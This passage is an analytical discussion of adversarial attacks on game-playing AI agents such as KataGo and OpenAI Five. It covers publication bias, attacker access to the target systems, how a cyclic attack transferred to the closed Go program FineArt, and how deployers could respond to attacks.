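The attacks on KataGo and the simulated robots show that brittleness does not require training against one outside target, but not how common such weaknesses are among strong agents. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works, and failures such as the first attempt on Simple Push may often go unreported. Researchers also choose systems they can run as often as they like. Wang and colleagues, for example, could query KataGo's network on any position and play as many training games against it as their computing resources allowed.

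OpenAI did not release the trained network behind OpenAI Five, so outside researchers could not train an adversary against it as they did with KataGo. Its public record therefore doesn't show whether its policy was robust or had a weakness as serious as KataGo's. Keeping a system private doesn't guarantee safety, since people learned the cyclic attack from attacks on KataGo and used it to beat FineArt, a closed Go program.

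Most of these attacks also assume that the victim's policy stays fixed. But a company that deploys a system can limit how many games an attacker plays, or retrain the system after a suspicious run of losses. The damage an attacker could do therefore depends partly on how quickly the company notices and responds, which tests on frozen copies don't measure.
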